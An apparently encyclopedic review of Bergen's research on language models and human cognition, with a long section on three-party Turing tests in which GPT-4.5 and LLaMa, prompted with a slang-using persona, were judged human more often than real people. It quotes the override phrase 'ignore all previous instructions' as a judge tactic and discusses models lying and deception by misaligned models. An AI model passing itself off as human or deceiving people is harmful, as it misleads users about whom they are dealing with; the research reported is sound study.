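Researchers traditionally estimated how predictable a word was by asking people to complete the sentence and counting how many chose that word. In *So Cloze yet so Far* (2022), Michaelov, Seana Coulson and Bergen found that language models predicted the size of the N400 better than these human guesses did. This may be partly because models can distinguish between unlikely words. If none of 50 people ends a sentence with "soup" or "gravel", both words score zero, but a model still gives each its own probability. Even so, the result is striking coming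 from Bergen, because text statistics closely track a signal that many researchers associate with meaning.

The match doesn't show that brains and models work alike. Jones notes that models trained to translate English into German also predict the brain activity of English speakers who aren't translating anything. The model's design may also matter less than it first seemed. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, can use every earlier word in a passage directly, while recurrent networks process one word at a time and carry forward a summary. A 2021 paper from the lab tried to explain why transformers predicted the N400 better. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024), by Michaelov, Catherine Arnett and Bergen, reported that by then recurrent models matched transformers.

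In 2026, Michaelov and Bergen reported that language models that predict text better also predict the N400 better, but not reading time (*Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*). If both measures reflected how predictable a word is, the better models should have predicted both better.

Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that the problem with reading time arises because current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers can. The models are trained on far more text than people read, and they retain both that text and the current passage more accurately. A word that slows a reader down may therefore be easy for a model to predict. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) supports this explanation. The models that best predict reading time behave like n-gram models, which use little more than how often short sequences of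 words occur.

Better prediction worsens models' fit to reading time but not to the N400, so the problem can't simply be that the models are too good at prediction. The two measures probably reflect different processes. Reading time may depend mostly on how common a short sequence of words is, while the N400 draws on broader knowledge of what is likely to come up. In the baseline method, the best model for one measure can therefore be a poor choice for another.

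### The order in which words arrive

A trained language model can match people even if it learned very differently. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Tyler Chang and Bergen compared how models and children learn 611 common early words. They trained four small models from scratch and measured the surprisal of each word at about 200 points during training. They counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached. For children, they used parents' reports to find the age at which half of children say the word.

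| Property of the word | Effect in the models | Effect in children |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Learned earlier | Learned earlier |
| Longer | Learned earlier | Learned later |
| Appears in longer sentences | Learned later in three of the four | Learned later |
| More concrete | No significant effect | Learned earlier |
| Noun rather than verb | Learned later in two, no difference in the others | Learned earlier |

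Word frequency alone explained more than 90 percent of the variation in when the models learned a word, but about 1 percent of the variation in when children did. The models' first words included "a", "and", "of" and "the", while children's included "ball", "daddy", "dog" and "woof". "Yum" was among the first words for children and among the last for the models.

Some of this difference between the models and children reflects what they had to learn from. The models trained on 852 million words and word pieces from books and Wikipedia, where "yum" is rare. Children hear roughly 19 million words in their first four years, mostly in much shorter sentences. Chang and Bergen reduced the problem by using recordings of speech to children to measure word frequency for children. Learning a word was also defined differently, because a child has to say the word and a model only has to predict it. A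 toddler may say "ball" early because it is easy to pronounce or because the toddler wants one.

Children learn concrete words earlier, but none of the four models did. If concrete words simply appeared in more helpful contexts, the models should have learned them earlier too. This fits Bergen's view that experience of the world matters, although the finding concerns how children first learn words, not whether adults simulate what they read.

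The models also went through similar stages, first predicting words by overall frequency, then by which words appeared next to each other, and only later in subtler ways. In 2025, Michaelov, Roger Levy and Bergen reported that training stages are consistent across models of different sizes and designs.

### Naming shapes with a partner

In all of these studies, people and models responded to fixed text. In conversation, people also adapt to each other. Two people who keep discussing the same odd shape might start with a long description and end up calling it "the ice skater". In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5 does this too. The study doesn't isolate what models learn from text alone, because GPT-5 can process images and developers train such chat models partly with human feedback.

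The partners saw the same ten figures, made of simple geometric shapes. On each turn, one described a figure and the other tried to pick it out, then they swapped roles. Over 50 turns, each figure came up five times. The researchers kept data from 109 students, who played with either another student or GPT-5 and weren't told which. The researchers also had copies of GPT-5 play each other.

Pairs of people chose correctly 81 percent of the time in the first ten turns and 93 percent in the last ten, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 copies started at 56 percent and reached 99 percent by the fourth set of ten, but their descriptions stayed well over 50 words long. Mixed pairs started at 54 percent and reached only about 70 percent by the end. People mostly compared the figures to things, as in "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to list triangles and their positions.

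To test whether style was the problem, the researchers ran a second experiment, telling GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions short and shorten them further as the game went on. Mixed pairs then used about as few words as human pairs, but their accuracy improved only slightly and remained well below that of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well, so the model could form short conventions with a suitable partner. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways from the start, so that each can build on the other's descriptions.

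## The Turing tests and Bergen's views on machines that pass as human

Jones and Bergen have also studied whether people can tell that they are talking to a machine. They use a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a practical substitute for the question "Can machines think?" A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person.

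Turing saw the game as a test of intelligence because judges could ask about almost anything, from chess to poetry. He predicted that within about fifty years, an average judge would identify the machine correctly at most 70 percent of the time after five minutes. The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, ran from 1990 to 2020, and no machine passed.

### Why a third player makes the test harder

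Turing's game has three parties. Researchers often use a simpler version with two, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. This version is easier to run because a game against a machine needs only one human player.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) gave several reasons why the original three-party version is harder for the machine. Judges can compare the machine directly with a real person, while judges with only one partner have to rely on a general idea of how people chat. They also know that exactly one of the two is human, so they can't pass the machine simply by assuming every partner is human, as a judge in the two-party version can.

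The scores also mean different things. People don't convince every judge that they are human, so a machine can score 50 percent in a two-party test and still seem less human than they do. Researchers score the three-party test by the machine's win rate:

win rate = games in which the judge picks the machine as the human ÷ all games against that machine

A win rate of 50 percent means that judges picked the machine as often as they picked the people it played against.

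Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, ran both versions of the test on the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which they instructed to act human. Judges identified the model in 18 of 41 two-party games (44 percent) and 22 of 31 three-party games (71 percent). The three-party games were also longer, and the researchers paid a bonus for correct answers and screened out inattentive players, so the third player may not explain the whole difference.

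Jones and Bergen began with the two-party version of the test. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they recruited players through social media and analysed 4,730 games on a public website. With its best instructions, GPT-4 convinced judges that it was human in 49.7 percent of 855 games, compared with 66 percent for people and 22 percent for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. With its worst instructions, GPT-4's rate was 6 percent. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they ran a controlled experiment with 500 paid participants. GPT-4 convinced judges 54 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for people. The published version, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), added a study of students in which GPT-4o scored 77 percent and people 71 percent.

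### The 2026 study

For the three-party study, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played up to eight rounds, half as the judge and half as the human whom the judge had to identify. Judges saw the two conversations side by side and had five minutes to question both partners. They then chose which partner they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained their choice. The machines waited before replying, with longer waits for longer messages, so that their speed wouldn't give them away.

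The researchers mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and they gave it the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models.

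They also included ELIZA as a control. A win rate near 50 percent could mean that judges were guessing or not paying attention, but this is much less likely if the same judges can reliably tell ELIZA from a person. GPT-4o with the basic prompt was a second comparison.

The final analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

| Machine | Win rate with students (%) | Win rate with online participants (%) | Wins / games, both groups | Overall win rate (%) |
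|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2 | 75.5 | 185 / 254 | 72.8 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45.4 | 64.7 | 139 / 247 | 56.3 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26.4 | 47.1 | 47 / 123 | 38.2 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 27.7 | 42.1 | 50 / 141 | 35.5 |
| ELIZA | 18.3 | 27.4 | 31 / 133 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 16.7 | 25.4 | 27 / 125 | 21.6 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 111 of 147 games against online participants and 74 of 107 against students, or about 73 percent overall. Its win rate was significantly above 50 percent in both groups, so judges took the model for the human more often than they did the real person. Without the persona, its win rate fell to about 36 percent, and it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

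The result for LLaMa is less clear. With the persona, it beat the human players online, while its 45 percent win rate among students was not significantly different from 50 percent. But 108 games are too few to establish a tie, since by a rough calculation the true win rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 55 percent.

Students were better than online participants at telling each machine from a human. Jones and Bergen suggest that this was because the students could draw on shared knowledge, such as where to eat lunch on campus. Even so, GPT-4.5 with the persona fooled the students more than two-thirds of the time.

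Jones and Bergen then ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants from Prolific. Nobody could end a game early, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games and LLaMa 56 percent, while ELIZA won 17 percent. GPT-5's lead over the human players was only borderline significant.

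### What the judges asked

Turing expected judges to ask about subjects such as chess and mathematics, but only 12 percent of the five-minute games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 percent. In 19 percent, they asked whether their partner was human.

The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. In the 2024 experiment, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75 percent of the time. The two studies used different versions of the test, but the change is consistent with models having become better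 at describing experiences they have never had. Jones and Bergen point out that the models' training text is full of descriptions of love and of wind on the face.

When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went. Many said they just had a feeling. Judges were especially likely to be right when they picked a partner as human because the partner didn't know something, so a model has to leave much of its knowledge out of its replies to pass as human.

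### Were the judges given a fair chance?

Rahimov and colleagues criticised the five-minute games as too short. Jones and Bergen later reported the 15-minute version, in which both language models still passed, but extra time may help judges a little. LLaMa, the only language model in both versions, won 65 percent of its five-minute games against online participants and 56 percent of its 15-minute games. That drop could be due to chance, but judges in the five-minute study also did better against LLaMa in longer games. Jones and Bergen suggest that a test lasting an hour or more might be harder to pass.

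Another objection is that the judges were untrained and earned nothing extra for being right. Jones and Bergen reply that the standard test uses ordinary people, and that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy. But participants rated their own knowledge, and using a chatbot is different from practising how to tell one from a person. In the 2023 study, judges became more accurate as they played more games. Jones and Bergen propose testing experts, paying judges for accuracy and letting them practise with feedback, which participants in the 2026 study did not get.

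Independent research suggests that expertise does help. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues reported 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. In the conversation task, judges read finished conversations and could not ask questions. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, they correctly labelled 66 percent of the human contributions but only 47 percent of the machines'. A group of 33 AI experts was better at recognising machine text. Simple computer programs also outperformed the human judges, so the text contained clues that most people missed.

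In the preprint, telling judges that half of the responses came from people made no significant difference to their verdicts. This suggests that the three-party test is harder for machines more because judges can compare the machine with a person than because they know the odds.

Judges who can ask their own questions have an advantage. In a live three-party test reported in an earlier draft by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), judges identified GPT-3.5 every time. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), by Rathi, Taylor, Bergen and colleagues, participants instead read transcripts of other judges' conversations. These readers judged GPT-4 to be human more often than they did real people.

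GPT-4 models have also done badly in live three-party tests. Rahimov and colleagues describe two studies by other researchers. Judges identified the machine 97 percent of the time in one and in nine games out of ten in the other. Jones and Bergen's success with GPT-4.5 may therefore have depended on the newer model as well as the persona. Their GPT-4o results can't separate the two effects, because they never gave that model the persona prompt in a three-party game.

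### Does a pass count if it depends on the prompt?

Neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMa passed reliably without the persona. Jones and Bergen argue that passing with the persona still counts because every artificial system needs some kind of instructions. ELIZA, for example, runs on rules that a programmer wrote. With no prompt, a language model would fail by identifying itself as an AI. They add that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt.

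These are good reasons to say that the model and the prompt passed together. However, the researchers worked out which character would convince the judges. The basic prompt had already told the models to seem human, but the models did not find an equally convincing character on their own.

Jones and Bergen also considered whether slang and casual grammar are just superficial tricks. They argue that tricks alone can't be enough, because a model has to seem more human than half of the real people it plays against. This argument is less convincing, because if judges decide mainly by style, as many of their explanations suggest, a model can beat a real person on style alone.

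### How a machine can seem more human than a person

A perfect imitation of a typical person should win half of its games. Responding to an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, Rahimov and colleagues argued that a machine doing better than people is a sign of a badly run experiment. They also thought it suspicious that judges in the three-party study failed to recognise ELIZA in almost a quarter of games.

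Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare their partners with their own ideas of people and machines. They cite Ernest Davis, who reviewed Bergen's first book, for this point. A machine can fit a judge's idea of a person better than a real person does. People also vary in how human they seem, so one person could regularly beat another. Perhaps the human players would have matched GPT-4.5 if the researchers had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

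The same reasoning helps explain ELIZA's wins. Many judges who picked ELIZA as the human thought an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic. They were paying attention but had the wrong idea of what a machine would do.

This reply explains how a machine could score above 50 percent in a valid experiment, but it weakens the claim that nobody can tell the difference. A judge who reversed every verdict about GPT-4.5 with the persona would have been right 73 percent of the time, so the model's messages must have differed from the human players' in ways that judges noticed but misread. With feedback, judges might learn to read those differences correctly.

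### Bergen's views

Bergen says the results change what the Turing test is about. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an article about the study, he noted that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so "raw brainpower" is no longer the issue. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," he said. He thinks Turing had mathematical and logical intelligence in mind, but that the models won partly by making the kinds of mistakes people make. The 2023 study offers some support for this, since GPT-4 generally did better when its instructions called for more spelling and grammar mistakes, although some of those comparisons involved few games.

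Other scholars also separate passing the test from being intelligent. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, a 2026 review, accepts that machines have passed the test as Turing first conceived it, but treats this as one piece of evidence among many. Jones and Bergen take much the same position. An August 2026 article in *Science* is more critical of the whole approach. It argues that researchers should stop measuring AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace people, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge.

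Bergen also told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but perhaps have less of "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The gap in results between the two prompts supports this for GPT-4.5 and LLaMa. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-5 only with the persona, so this may not hold for newer models.

His practical concern is persuasion. He said many people would like to use bots to get others to reveal their social security numbers, vote for a particular party or buy a product. The 2023 paper with Jones mentions deception by misaligned models as a possible danger, but his comments in the article don't address regulation, alignment or extreme risks from AI.

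Jones put more emphasis on lying. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," he told UC San Diego, adding that they seem very good at it. He also said people should be much less confident that strangers they meet online are human.

In the 2026 paper, Jones and Bergen warn about "counterfeit people", a phrase they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Machines that pass as human could take over jobs that involve short conversations, and people might spend time with them instead of with each other. Companies that control the machines could then influence their users' opinions. Jones and Bergen also worry that simulated conversation could make real conversation less valuable, much as counterfeit money reduces the value of real money. The experiments show that machines can pass as human for up to 15 minutes, but they don't test these longer-term effects. The danger may be greater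 than the results suggest, because the judges knew that one of their partners was a machine, while people outside a laboratory often have no reason to suspect it.

Bergen co-wrote two other papers on the subject in 2026. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Language Statistics*, with Jones, reviews the risks of manipulation, persuasion and deception by language models. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, with Sam Taylor, examines whether models deceive without being told to when it would benefit them. The Turing tests can't show this, because the models were instructed to pretend to be human.
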